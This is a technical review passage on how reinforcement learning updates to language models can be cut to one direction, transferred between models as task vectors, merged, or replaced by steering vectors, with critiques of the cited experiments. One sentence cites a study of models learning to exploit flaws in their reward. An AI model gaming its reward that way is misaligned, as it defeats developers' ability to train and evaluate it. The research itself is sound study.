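Researchers can also train every weight, discard most of the resulting update and test the model with what is left. If the model keeps its score, the score didn't depend on the discarded part. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, report that after reinforcement learning, keeping a single direction of each weight matrix's update preserves almost all of the improvement in reasoning.

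The method relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece is a column u times a row vᵀ, both of length 1, multiplied by a strength σ. The strongest piece comes first. The row picks out a pattern in the layer's input, and the column is the direction the layer's output moves when that pattern appears.

1. Subtract the starting weights from the trained weights to get ΔW for each matrix.
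2. Decompose ΔW and keep only σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.
3. Multiply that piece by ‖ΔW‖ / σ₁, so that its Frobenius norm equals that of the whole update.
4. Add the result to the starting weights and test the model.

For example, the 2 × 2 update with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a piece whose entries are all 2, with strength 4, and a piece with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with strength 2. The norm of the update is √(9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 4.47, and the norm of the first piece is 4. Rescaling the first piece to match the update's norm multiplies it by 4.47/4 = 1.12, so each entry becomes 2.24.

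### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

Cai and colleagues tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families. They count 13 models and ten training methods, but the ten include SFT, distillation and preference training, which mostly serve as comparisons. On average, models with the update cut down to one direction kept 99.17% of the accuracy of the models trained by reinforcement learning.

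That figure is a ratio of final scores, although the abstract describes it as a share of the gain. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 62.0% on MATH before reinforcement learning, 76.2% after it, and 75.8% with only the leading directions of the update. The cut-down model therefore kept 99.5% of the fully trained model's accuracy and 97.2% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

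Other kinds of training gave very different results. The table shows MATH500 accuracy as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy.

| Training | Average norm of the update | Share of norm in the leading direction | Accuracy kept with one direction | Accuracy kept with 90% of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Preference training | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62% | 93% |
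| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56% | 89% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 47% |
| Ordinary distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 23% |

With one direction, the SFT model does far worse than its starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base. It keeps only 2.5% of its trained accuracy, while the base model scores 73.9% on MATH in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Rescaling may be part of the reason. The SFT update is about a thousand times larger than the reinforcement learning one, and rescaling gives one direction the size of the whole update, making it 13 times as strong as training did. In the table, the share of accuracy kept with one direction falls steadily as the norm of the update rises.

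However, rescaling can't explain the last column. The weakest tenth of the directions holds at most a tenth of the squared norm, so removing it and rescaling strengthens the rest by no more than 5.4%. The SFT model still lost more than half its accuracy. This SFT update needed many directions, but other successful SFT updates may not. On a larger model, Ward and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters on reasoning traces and kept most of the performance of full fine-tuning.

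### Full rank with one useful direction

Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates from reinforcement learning have nearly the maximum possible rank. This is compatible with these results, because rank counts every direction with a nonzero strength, while the cutting experiment measures how many directions are needed to preserve a test score.

Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 update has one direction of strength 10 and 4,095 directions of strength 0.8. Its rank is 4,096, the maximum, and its norm is √(100 + 4,095 × 0.64) = 52.2. The leading direction has 19% of the norm, about the share that Cai and colleagues measured, and under 4% of the squared norm. If the other directions have little effect on maths answers, the update has a functional rank of one for a maths test, despite its full numerical rank.

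Real updates have a similar shape. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) found one strong direction followed by a long tail of weaker ones that together hold most of the squared norm. The first direction is often only modestly stronger than the second. They list 20 matrices of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in which the second direction is at most 70% as strong as the first; the layers of a model of this type contain 196 matrices.

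The proposed explanation for the strong direction is that each token contributes a rank-1 matrix to the gradient, the outer product of an error signal and the layer's input. But a sum of many rank-1 matrices can have any rank, so one direction stands out only if many tokens' contributions point in a similar direction. The same formula applies to SFT, so it can't by itself explain why the two kinds of training differ.

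### What rescaling adds

The leading direction has little effect at its original strength. Cai and colleagues varied the strength and got the best accuracy at about 70% of the full update's norm. Training gave the direction 19.3% of the norm, so it is about 3.6 times as strong in the best one-direction model as in the trained model.

Directions other than the leading one probably supplied part of the gain in the trained model. When Cai and colleagues tested directions one at a time, several other strong ones also improved reasoning, though less than the leading one, and the benefit shrank as the directions got weaker. This suggests that the strong directions have overlapping effects, so one can replace the others when amplified. The leading direction is enough to produce the gain, but researchers would have to remove it and keep the rest to find out whether it is necessary.

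Another useful control is a random direction of the same norm. Ji and colleagues tried this, but on a different model that also processes images. They added the update to that model at 5% strength, along with 5% of the earlier differences between the two models. The table shows scores on MathVista, a set of 1,000 maths questions with images.

| What they added | MathVista score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 |
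| Whole update | 76.7 |
| Leading direction, original strength | 75.2 |
| Leading direction, rescaled | 81.0 |
| 16 strongest directions, rescaled | 78.3 |
| Weakest direction, rescaled | 73.1 |
| Random direction, same norm (mean of ten) | 74.1 |

None of the ten random directions scored above 74.7, so neither the low rank nor the size of the update explains the gain. This is good evidence that the direction found by training matters in the second model, but trying random directions in the model that was trained would test Cai and colleagues' claim more directly.

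### What the leading direction leaves out

Ye and colleagues replaced the accumulated weight update with its leading directions every ten steps of GRPO, then continued training. They did this with a Qwen model on number puzzles and a Llama model on GSM8K. Training rewards were clearly lower than in an ordinary run, but test accuracy was only slightly lower.

They conclude that the other directions mostly help the model overfit its training problems. This would make sense if the model saw those problems repeatedly, but on a first pass through the data, each reward comes from a problem the model hasn't trained on yet, so memorised answers can't raise the reward. The experiment is stronger evidence that the leading directions are enough for the test score than that the other directions cause overfitting.

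The other directions do affect performance outside maths. Ye and colleagues also cut each finished model's update once, down to one direction. Across four models trained only by reinforcement learning, scores fell in 15 of 16 comparisons on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge and safety, usually by three to five points. They conclude that the discarded directions maintain these abilities.

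The results for one of these models suggest a different explanation. The table compares it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be its starting model.

| Test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | Leading directions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 78.7 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 45.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
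| SafetyBench | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

On three of the four tests, the cut-down model scored below the starting model. The starting model also lacked the discarded directions, so their absence alone can't explain the loss. Either the leading direction does some damage that the other directions normally offset, or amplifying it causes the damage. Testing the same direction at several strengths would help to show which. On MMLU-Pro, the leading directions kept only 58% of the gain, so "almost all of the improvement" holds for maths tests but not for every test that reinforcement learning improves.

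A fifth model, based on Llama, did much better on three of the four tests after the cut, and its SafetyBench score rose from 45.2% to 66.1%. Its training had included two rounds of SFT. Ye and colleagues suggest that the cut undid some of the forgetting that SFT had caused, and they warn that such a model may also lose its reasoning gains.

### Predicting later checkpoints

Cai and colleagues also claim that the leading direction changes linearly during training, so early checkpoints predict later ones. Their method, AlphaRL, fits a line relating each matrix's scaled column u₁ to the model's MATH500 accuracy at each checkpoint, then uses that line to calculate the column for the final accuracy. The table shows averages over six tests for Qwen3-8B-Base, with predictions made after 40% of training.

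| Algorithm | At 40% of training | With AlphaRL | Fully trained | Share of the remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 66% |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 47% |

The paper reports reaching over 96% of final performance overall, but the GRPO model had already reached 88% before the prediction. AlphaRL also sets its target relative to the fully trained model's accuracy, and anyone using it to skip the rest of training would have to guess that accuracy.

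The reported linear fit, with an average R² of 0.914, is weaker evidence than these predictions. R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains. Each column has thousands of entries, and this kind of regression can closely fit even random columns when there are far fewer checkpoints than entries. Testing the fit on later checkpoints avoids the problem. Chen, Qian and colleagues did this in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026), using ten checkpoints to predict the next five. For more than half of the updates, R² was below zero, meaning that the line did worse than always predicting the average.

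Wei and colleagues had more success with a different kind of "rank 1". For each training step, they flatten a matrix's update into one row, then stack the rows and keep the main direction of change over time. That direction can be a full-rank matrix, so the result shows that training moves along a nearly straight path but reveals little about the rank of the update. With 15% to 20% of the training steps, their method recovered 94% to 117% of the average gain on three Qwen models, while AlphaRL recovered 65% to 77%. Predictions further ahead can fail badly. When the method used the first 50 steps to predict Qwen3-8B-Base at step 1,000, the predicted model scored 22.7% on MATH, far below the model before fine-tuning.

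*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds that the leading directions drift more between steps 20 and 80 when the model learns to exploit flaws in the reward than in clean training.

### Evidence about where the ability came from

Cutting an update shows that most of it was unnecessary for a test score. It doesn't show whether the remaining direction brought out an old ability or added a new one, because researchers make the cut only after training has produced the gain. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (2026) proposes that the useful part of the update lies within the directions that the base model's matrices already use. Even if that is right, training could produce a new ability by combining those directions in a new way.

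A dominant direction may not represent a reasoning skill. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) examines the output head, the matrix that turns the model's final internal state into a score for each token. When training gave more weight to failures than to successes, the update to this matrix stayed close to rank 1. Its leading direction pushed the scores of more than 99.9% of tokens the same way, including tokens from unrelated languages. One model trained this way solved 60.5% of a set of coding problems within 100 tries, compared with 62.5% and 66.0% for models trained with two other methods.

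Two experiments by Cai and colleagues give better evidence for elicitation and don't depend on the size of the update. In the first, they gave the base model only the first 20 tokens of the cut-down model's answers and let it continue. It performed nearly as well as the fully trained model. In their printed example, the answer opens by restating the problem in a conversational tone, with no mathematical work. If such openings are typical, the base model could already do most of the mathematical work.

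In the second experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play Kuhn poker, a simple card game, against itself. Its MATH500 score rose from 45% early in training to 77% at the end, and keeping only the leading directions of the update also gave 77%. Poker games contain no competition maths, so the model must already have had the mathematical knowledge. Training may have taught it useful habits, such as checking its work, or just a better answer format. When Wei and colleagues tested the same base model, it scored 64.0% on MATH, so some of the 32-point rise may come from an unsuitable prompt or format at the start.

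## Adding a reasoning update to another model

Researchers can also subtract one checkpoint from another and add the difference to a third model that never had the training. This sometimes improves the third model's reasoning by a large amount. The improvement is only weak evidence that the third model already had the ability, because abilities that a model was taught can be transferred the same way.

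### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named such a difference a task vector. Adding one to a recipient with weights θ gives

θ_new = θ + λ(θ_ft − θ_pre)

where θ_pre and θ_ft are the donor's weights before and after fine-tuning and λ is a strength chosen on held-out data. Subtracting a vector works too. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. A random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%.

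Adding a task vector means adding each of its numbers to the weight in the same position, so donor and recipient need the same architecture. Language models also need the same tokenizer, or a given row of the embedding matrix will stand for different tokens in the two models. Even then, the two models may order their neurons differently. Reordering the neurons in a layer, and the matching weights in the next, leaves a model's behaviour unchanged but moves its weights, so a task vector made for the old order would change the wrong neurons. Models trained from different random starting points have unrelated orders, while models fine-tuned from a common ancestor mostly keep the ancestor's. All the experiments of Ilharco and colleagues used a common ancestor, and the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists one as a requirement.

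*Chat Vector* (2023) applied the method to chat models. It subtracted the weights of Llama 2 from those of Llama 2 Chat and added the difference to a copy of Llama 2 that had been further pretrained in another language. The resulting model followed instructions in that language.

### Reasoning Vectors

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate what reinforcement learning adds. For Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, they took two public checkpoints of each size, both trained on the GSM8K training problems, one with SFT and the other with GRPO. They subtracted the SFT weights from the GRPO weights, hoping to cancel what both had learned from the data. They then added the difference at full strength to the Qwen2.5-Instruct model of the same size.

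The smaller model's reported gains are 4.9 points on GSM8K, 4.3 on HumanEval and 12.3 on BigBenchHard, a set of logic and tracking puzzles. These gains combine the effects of the reasoning update and the prompt "Think step by step", which the baseline did not receive.

| Test | 1.5B: before | Vector | Vector and prompt | 7B: before | Vector | Vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
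| HumanEval | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BigBenchHard | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

The vector alone added 2.6, 2.2 and 10.2 points on the three headline tests. Zbeeb and colleagues never gave the prompt to the unmodified Instruct model, so the prompt by itself may do everything the vector does.

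The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 55.3% on GSM8K here, but Kulkarni and colleagues measured 91.7% for the same model. A prompt or grading problem probably explains most of the 36-point gap, and a vector that recovered a few of those points would look like an improvement in reasoning. Similarly, the small model started at 6.7% on BigBenchHard, although three of the five tasks in this version are multiple choice and random guessing would score about 11% overall. A score below chance usually means that the grader failed to parse many of the answers.

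Each result comes from a single run. The 10-point gain on BigBenchHard is too large to be sampling noise, but the 2.6-point gain on GSM8K is only about 1.3 standard errors. Some support for the GSM8K gain comes from three altered versions of the test, with harder numbers, irrelevant digits or shuffled sentences, where the vector also added 2.6 to 3.7 points.

Subtracting the vector from the small model lowered its GSM8K score to 33.4%, which the paper reports as a drop of 11.8 points and treats as strong evidence that the vector contributes to reasoning. However, the paper doesn't test a random vector of equal norm, which might also lower the score. In the image experiment described earlier, all ten random directions that Ji and colleagues tried left the recipient below its starting score. Adding the vector helps and subtracting it hurts, which is some evidence that its direction matters,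 but the size of the drop is hard to interpret without that control.

It is also unclear what the vector contains. The paper describes the GRPO checkpoint both as a counterpart to the SFT one and as "further trained". Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, read the two checkpoints as separate branches from the same base model. If so, the vector is the reinforcement learning update minus the SFT update. SFT updates tend to be far larger (about a thousand times in the comparison by Cai and colleagues), so the vector could be mostly the SFT update with its sign reversed. Subtracting it would then be much like giving the Instruct model SFT on GSM8K, and the drop to 33.4% might show only that such training harms the model.

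### Larger gains between models with a common ancestor

In *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025) give much stronger evidence that reasoning can transfer. They started with Nemotron-Nano, a reasoning model that Nvidia built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They subtracted the Llama weights from it and added the difference to Tülu 3, which the research institute AI2 had developed separately from the same Llama base model. The scores are averages over eight runs.

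| Test | Tülu 3 | Tülu 3 with the update | Nemotron-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 39.6 | 83.4 | 91.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 16.1 | 58.8 | 60.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 24.7 | 87.2 | 92.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 4.6 | 55.9 | 58.4 |
| Average of six tests | 29.3 | 63.3 | 69.7 |

Tülu 3 gained 34.0 points on average, 87% of the 38.9-point gap between Nemotron-Nano and its own starting model. Answer format can't plausibly explain a rise from 4.6% to 55.9% on AIME.

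Horoi and colleagues also tried matching the two models' coordinates first. They reordered Tülu 3's neurons and rotated and rescaled parts of its attention layers to resemble Llama-3.1-Instruct, without changing what Tülu 3 computes. This raised the average only to 63.8% or 64.4%, depending on the matching method. The small gain mostly shows that the two models already shared their coordinates, though the paper presents alignment as a significant improvement.

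Updates from SFT on long reasoning traces can transfer too. In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025) took the update that produced s1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,000 traces, and added it to a Japanese version of the Qwen model. The Japanese model then solved 16 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in English, up from 7, and 10 in Japanese translation, up from 4. They ran the test once and marked a response correct if it contained the right number anywhere. This rule favours a model that has started to write long traces, because long traces mention many numbers.

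The update doesn't always work at full strength. In the image experiment of Ji and colleagues, raising the strength of the whole update from 5% to 20% left the Qwen-based model slightly worse than with no update. At 5%, the method also improved models based on Llama and Mistral, each using a donor from its own family. The whole update raised MathVista scores by 1.7 points for the Llama-based model and 0.8 for the Mistral-based one, and the rescaled leading direction raised them by 4.8 and 2.2.

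### Successive releases of a model

A developer who has fine-tuned one release of a model would like to reuse that work on the next. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested such reuse by swapping the updates that turned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 and 3.1 base models into their Instruct versions.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
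|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 34.5 |
| with the update from 3.1 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 36.4 |
| with the update from 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 80.5 |

The MATH scores depend mostly on which update is added. The two base models start within two points of each other, but either one scores far higher with the 3.1 update than with the 3.0 update. The later training may have taught more mathematics or brought out more of what both base models already knew, and the results of the exchange are consistent with either explanation.

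Lin and colleagues then tested the limits of transfer on five checkpoints that AI2 saved while pretraining OLMo 2 7B. The last two come from a second stage of pretraining, which used better web text as well as science and maths material. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 maths examples and added each update to the other checkpoints. The table shows GSM8K scores for four of the five.

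| Recipient | Alone | Update from early stage 1 | Update from end of stage 1 | Update from mid-stage 2 | Update from end of stage 2 | Direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage 1 | 13.2 | – | 14.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 45.1 |
| End of stage 1 | 24.4 | 32.0 | – | 22.6 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| Mid-stage 2 | 64.5 | 27.5 | 68.6 | – | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| End of stage 2 | 65.5 | 19.6 | 70.3 | 77.1 | – | 75.5 |

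Transferring an update between the two stage-2 checkpoints works about as well as direct fine-tuning, but transferring one between distant checkpoints often does nothing or causes serious harm. Lin and colleagues conclude that stronger models make better use of a transferred update and that transfer works best between models with similar weights. Their experiments can't fully separate these two explanations, because the strongest checkpoints are also only 6,000 training steps apart, while the stage-1 checkpoints are hundreds of thousands of steps apart.

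### Models of different sizes and families

Researchers can't add an update directly to a model of a different size, because the two models' matrices have different shapes, so they have to translate it first. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) does this by matching the update's effect on each layer's internal signals, using rotations that align the two models' representations. It reports successful transfer between models with different widths and pretraining data.

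*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) transfers updates from the 3-billion-parameter T5 language model to the smaller T5-Large, and between image models. It confirms that updates don't transfer directly between different parameter spaces. The T5 test trains a new classifier on top of the recipient's encoder, so an improvement means that the encoder's output has become more useful, which is a much weaker result than the model solving a competition problem unaided.

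Sources disagree about transfer between model families. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) presents a method for moving LoRA adapters between families without training data, by aligning the main singular directions of the two models' matrices. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) objects that this method relies on a correspondence between the two models' singular vectors and doesn't generalise across families. Zbeeb and colleagues call the transfer of reasoning between families, such as from Llama to Qwen, an open question. The large reasoning gains described above all come from transfers between models in the same family.

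### Merging two models trained by reinforcement learning

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparsity Curse* that two models trained with reinforcement learning are hard to combine, even though the training changes so few stored weights. They averaged the weights of pairs of public models that shared a starting point. The table shows one pair trained by RLVR and one by SFT, both built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

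| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| The two RLVR models | 87.3 and 90.8 | 72.5 and 80.1 |
| Their average | 82.4 | 63.0 |
| Their merger with the proposed remedy | 86.6 | 70.8 |
| The two SFT models | 86.8 and 86.2 | 71.5 and 45.5 |
| Their average | 94.2 | 71.9 |

Wu and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the updates. Separate RLVR runs often change the same weights, but the changes are nearly orthogonal, meaning their directions are unrelated. They propose that each run finds its own fragile "shortcut" and that averaging two runs disrupts both shortcuts. In a two-dimensional projection of the models' internal signals, the averaged SFT model lies in a region its parents also occupy, while the averaged RLVR model lies in an unstable gap.

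Orthogonality is a doubtful explanation for why updates combine well, because unrelated updates are nearly orthogonal by default. Two random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.0002 in magnitude. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were nearly orthogonal and suggested that this was why they combined well. Tang and colleagues found the same of SFT and reinforcement learning updates, and gave it as the reason they could add them together. Sparsity doesn't explain the damage well either. Of the three 7-billion-parameter RLVR models, the one with the least sparse update (47% of weights unchanged) was in the pair that lost most on MATH.

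The comparison with SFT also has weaknesses. One SFT model had fallen to 45.5% on MATH, and averaging mainly returned it to its starting model's level. The improvement on GSM8K is more impressive. Averaging the 1.5-billion-parameter SFT pair gave a MATH score below the mean of the two original models' scores. Two different RLVR pairs of that size have identical scores after averaging, 55.64% on GSM8K and 47.34% on MATH, which suggests a copying error.

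The proposed remedy, SAR-Merging, has three steps:

1. Where the two updates push a weight in opposite directions, it keeps the change from the model whose answers are more sensitive to that weight, as measured by the diagonal Fisher. Elsewhere it adds the changes.
2. Among weights that only one model changed, it randomly drops some of the smaller changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.
3. It scales the result and adds it to the starting model.

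SAR-Merging works much better than averaging. When a maths model and a coding model were merged, averaging reduced the HumanEval score from the coding model's 36.6% to 15.2%, while SAR-Merging reduced it only to 30.9%. On MATH, however, all three pairs of 7-billion-parameter RLVR models merged this way still scored below Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model without either update.

These failures involve combining two reinforcement learning updates, so they are compatible with the success of Horoi and colleagues, who added one reasoning update to a model that had none.

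### Taught abilities can transfer too

Suppose fine-tuning makes a model memorise a list of invented phone numbers. Adding the task vector at full strength to the original model reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. If the task vector were instead added to a model with very slightly different weights, that model would also output the numbers, because a network's outputs change smoothly with its weights. So memorised facts must transfer between sufficiently similar models, but only experiments can show how similar the models need to be.

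*Chat Vector* suggests that the recipient can be quite different. Its final model is a sum, and the terms can be grouped in two ways:

θ_language + (θ_chat − θ_pre) = θ_chat + (θ_language − θ_pre)

The left-hand side describes the sum as adding instruction-following to a model with extra pretraining on a new language. The right-hand side describes the same result as adding the language to Llama 2 Chat. If a successful transfer proved that the recipient already had the ability, we would have to conclude both that the model pretrained on the new language could already follow instructions and that Llama 2 Chat was already as good at the language as that model. The second conclusion is hard to accept, because the extra pretraining presumably taught at least some of the language. The Japanese reasoning model can be described in the same two ways.

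Tang and colleagues did something similar with facts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a set of documents with SFT, then used reinforcement learning to train it to use what it had learned. They saved the difference in weights between the two stages as a "skill vector" and added it to a model that had been through SFT on other documents. The resulting model answered 56.9% of questions about those documents without having them in its prompt, against 47.0% for the best earlier method. On tests of using software tools from memory, the skill vector raised success rates by 10.3 points on average. The same addition can also be viewed as transferring newly learned facts into a model that already has the skill. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the documents in the question test come from Wikipedia and Qwen may have read them in pretraining.

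*DKL* (2026) proposes making such a transfer deliberately. It trains an adapter on new documents using the base model, then combines the adapter with the instruction-tuned model.

Lin and colleagues tried transferring language training from one model release to another. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 15,000 examples in each of three languages and added the weight updates to Llama 3.1 Instruct. They tested the results on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

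| Language | 3.0 Instruct | 3.0 after fine-tuning | 3.1 Instruct | 3.1 with the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 30.8 | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |
| Malagasy | 23.1 | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Sinhala | 23.3 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

The Turkish update transferred completely. But 15,000 examples are few for learning a language, and Llama had probably been trained on a good deal of Turkish already, so the update may have elicited an existing ability. Malagasy is a better candidate for an update that taught something new, because Llama 3.0 started at chance, though the gain was small. The Sinhala update didn't help Llama 3.1, which already scored higher than the fine-tuned 3.0 model.

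A task vector is much larger than a 13-parameter update. The one that Horoi and colleagues transferred has about 8 billion entries, or 16 gigabytes in bf16, which leaves plenty of room for material taught during fine-tuning.

### Recipients known to have or lack the ability

For transfer to distinguish elicitation from teaching, researchers need separate evidence of what the recipient could do beforehand.

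| Recipient | If the addition works | If the addition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Known to have the ability | Fits elicitation, though the update might also have supplied the ability | The update doesn't suit the recipient's weights |
| Known to lack the ability | The update supplied at least part of it | The update needs something the recipient lacks, or doesn't suit its weights |

In the OLMo experiments, the checkpoint from the end of stage 2 solved 65.5% of GSM8K on its own but only 19.6% with the earliest update added. A failed transfer therefore does not show that the recipient lacks the ability. It also does not show that the recipient cannot learn it, since direct fine-tuning raised the earliest checkpoint from 13.2% to 45.1%, even though the later updates barely helped it.

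Checking whether the same update can change the model's performance on something else helps distinguish a missing ability from mismatched weights. Lin and colleagues ran a suitable experiment, though for another purpose. They took the full update that turned the finished OLMo 2 base model into its Instruct version and added it to the checkpoint from the end of stage 1, which had not been trained on the second stage's maths material.

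| Test | Gain in the finished base model | Gain in the stage-1 checkpoint | Stage-1 checkpoint with the update | OLMo 2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 52.6 | 52.6 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| GSM8K | 18.1 | 15.8 | 40.2 | 85.3 |
| MATH | 10.5 | 4.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 |

The gain in instruction-following transferred in full, so the update suited the recipient's weights. Less than half of the gain on MATH transferred, and the recipient stayed far behind OLMo 2 Instruct on both maths tests. This fits the view that the update relied partly on mathematics learned in stage 2 and couldn't replace it. When Lin and colleagues added the same update to a checkpoint that still scored at chance on general knowledge questions, neither instruction-following nor maths improved noticeably.

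Tülu 3 would be the most useful recipient to examine next. Sampling it hundreds of times on each AIME problem before adding the reasoning update would show which ones it can already solve. If the updated model reliably solved problems that the original never solved in any of those attempts, the update would be doing more than making the model more likely to give answers it could already reach.

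## What small updates do inside the model

A weight update affects a model's answers only by changing its activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs. Researchers can also change activations directly, without changing the weights, and see whether the reasoning improves. The change is sometimes simple enough to interpret, which makes it better evidence about elicitation than the size of a weight update.

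### Activations and steering vectors

For each token, a language model passes a list of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Each layer takes the list as input and adds its result to it, and the output head converts the final list into token scores.

A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at some layer:

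h' = h + αv

where h is the activations, v is the vector and α is its strength. One way to find v is to average the activations on text that shows some behaviour and subtract the average on ordinary text. Another is to start with v at zero and train it, with all the weights frozen.

A trained vector is a very small update. One vector for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers comes to 131,072 numbers, as many as a rank-16 adapter for a single matrix. Each layer's vector is the same at every token of every problem. Researchers can multiply a vector by the output head to see which tokens it makes more likely, a method called the logit lens. The method is most reliable at the last layer, because later layers can transform a vector added earlier.

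### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer in four Qwen and Llama models and compared them with full fine-tuning and rank-4 LoRA adapters. On GSM8K, the vectors raised the Llama-3.1-8B base model's score from 1.1% to 70.4%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 76.5%. They conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has.

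The gap recovered is 92%, but the starting score is again too low. Lin and colleagues measured 56.6% for the same base model, and with that starting score the gap recovered is 69%. The starting scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K vary even more. Sinii and colleagues report 29.3%, Kulkarni and colleagues measured 41.5%, and Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, measured 83.8%. With its trained vectors, the model scored 79.9%, which is below the highest of these starting scores. The reward required the answer to be in a box, so part of the gain probably came from learning to box answers.

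*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, also tested the starting models with greedy decoding. The table shows average scores on six maths tests. All scores except those in the greedy row come from sampled answers.

| Setup | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, sampled | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Before training, greedy | 24.8 | 21.5 |
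| One vector, at layer 14 | 40.0 | 24.0 |
| One vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

When the gap is measured from the greedy scores, the vectors at every layer recovered 95% of it for Qwen and 88% for Llama, where the gap is only 4.9 points. As a control, the researchers trained vectors constrained to be orthogonal to the original ones at two layers, and neither did as well.

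The vector at Qwen's last layer has the simplest explanation. On its own, it raised the sampled average to 29.4%, achieving about half the gain from full fine-tuning. The logit lens showed that it mostly favoured the token "To", and its effect was concentrated on the first token of the answer. The researchers then removed the vector and put "To" at the start of each answer instead. This raised the untrained model's score by 10 to 11 points with either sampling or greedy decoding, about three quarters of what the vector had added.

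This is strong evidence for elicitation because we know what the update contains, whereas a parameter count only limits what it could contain. The content is one word, which gives no information about how to solve any particular problem. Cai and colleagues got a similar result when they gave a base model the first 20 tokens of a trained model's answers. For Llama, the corresponding word was "Step", and the last-layer vector had a much smaller effect.

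The other vectors are harder to interpret. The one at Qwen's second-to-last layer also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early. Vectors at the middle layers helped more, but how they work is unclear. The vectors are also partly specific to the model they were trained on. Vectors trained on the Llama base model gave the Instruct version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, while vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

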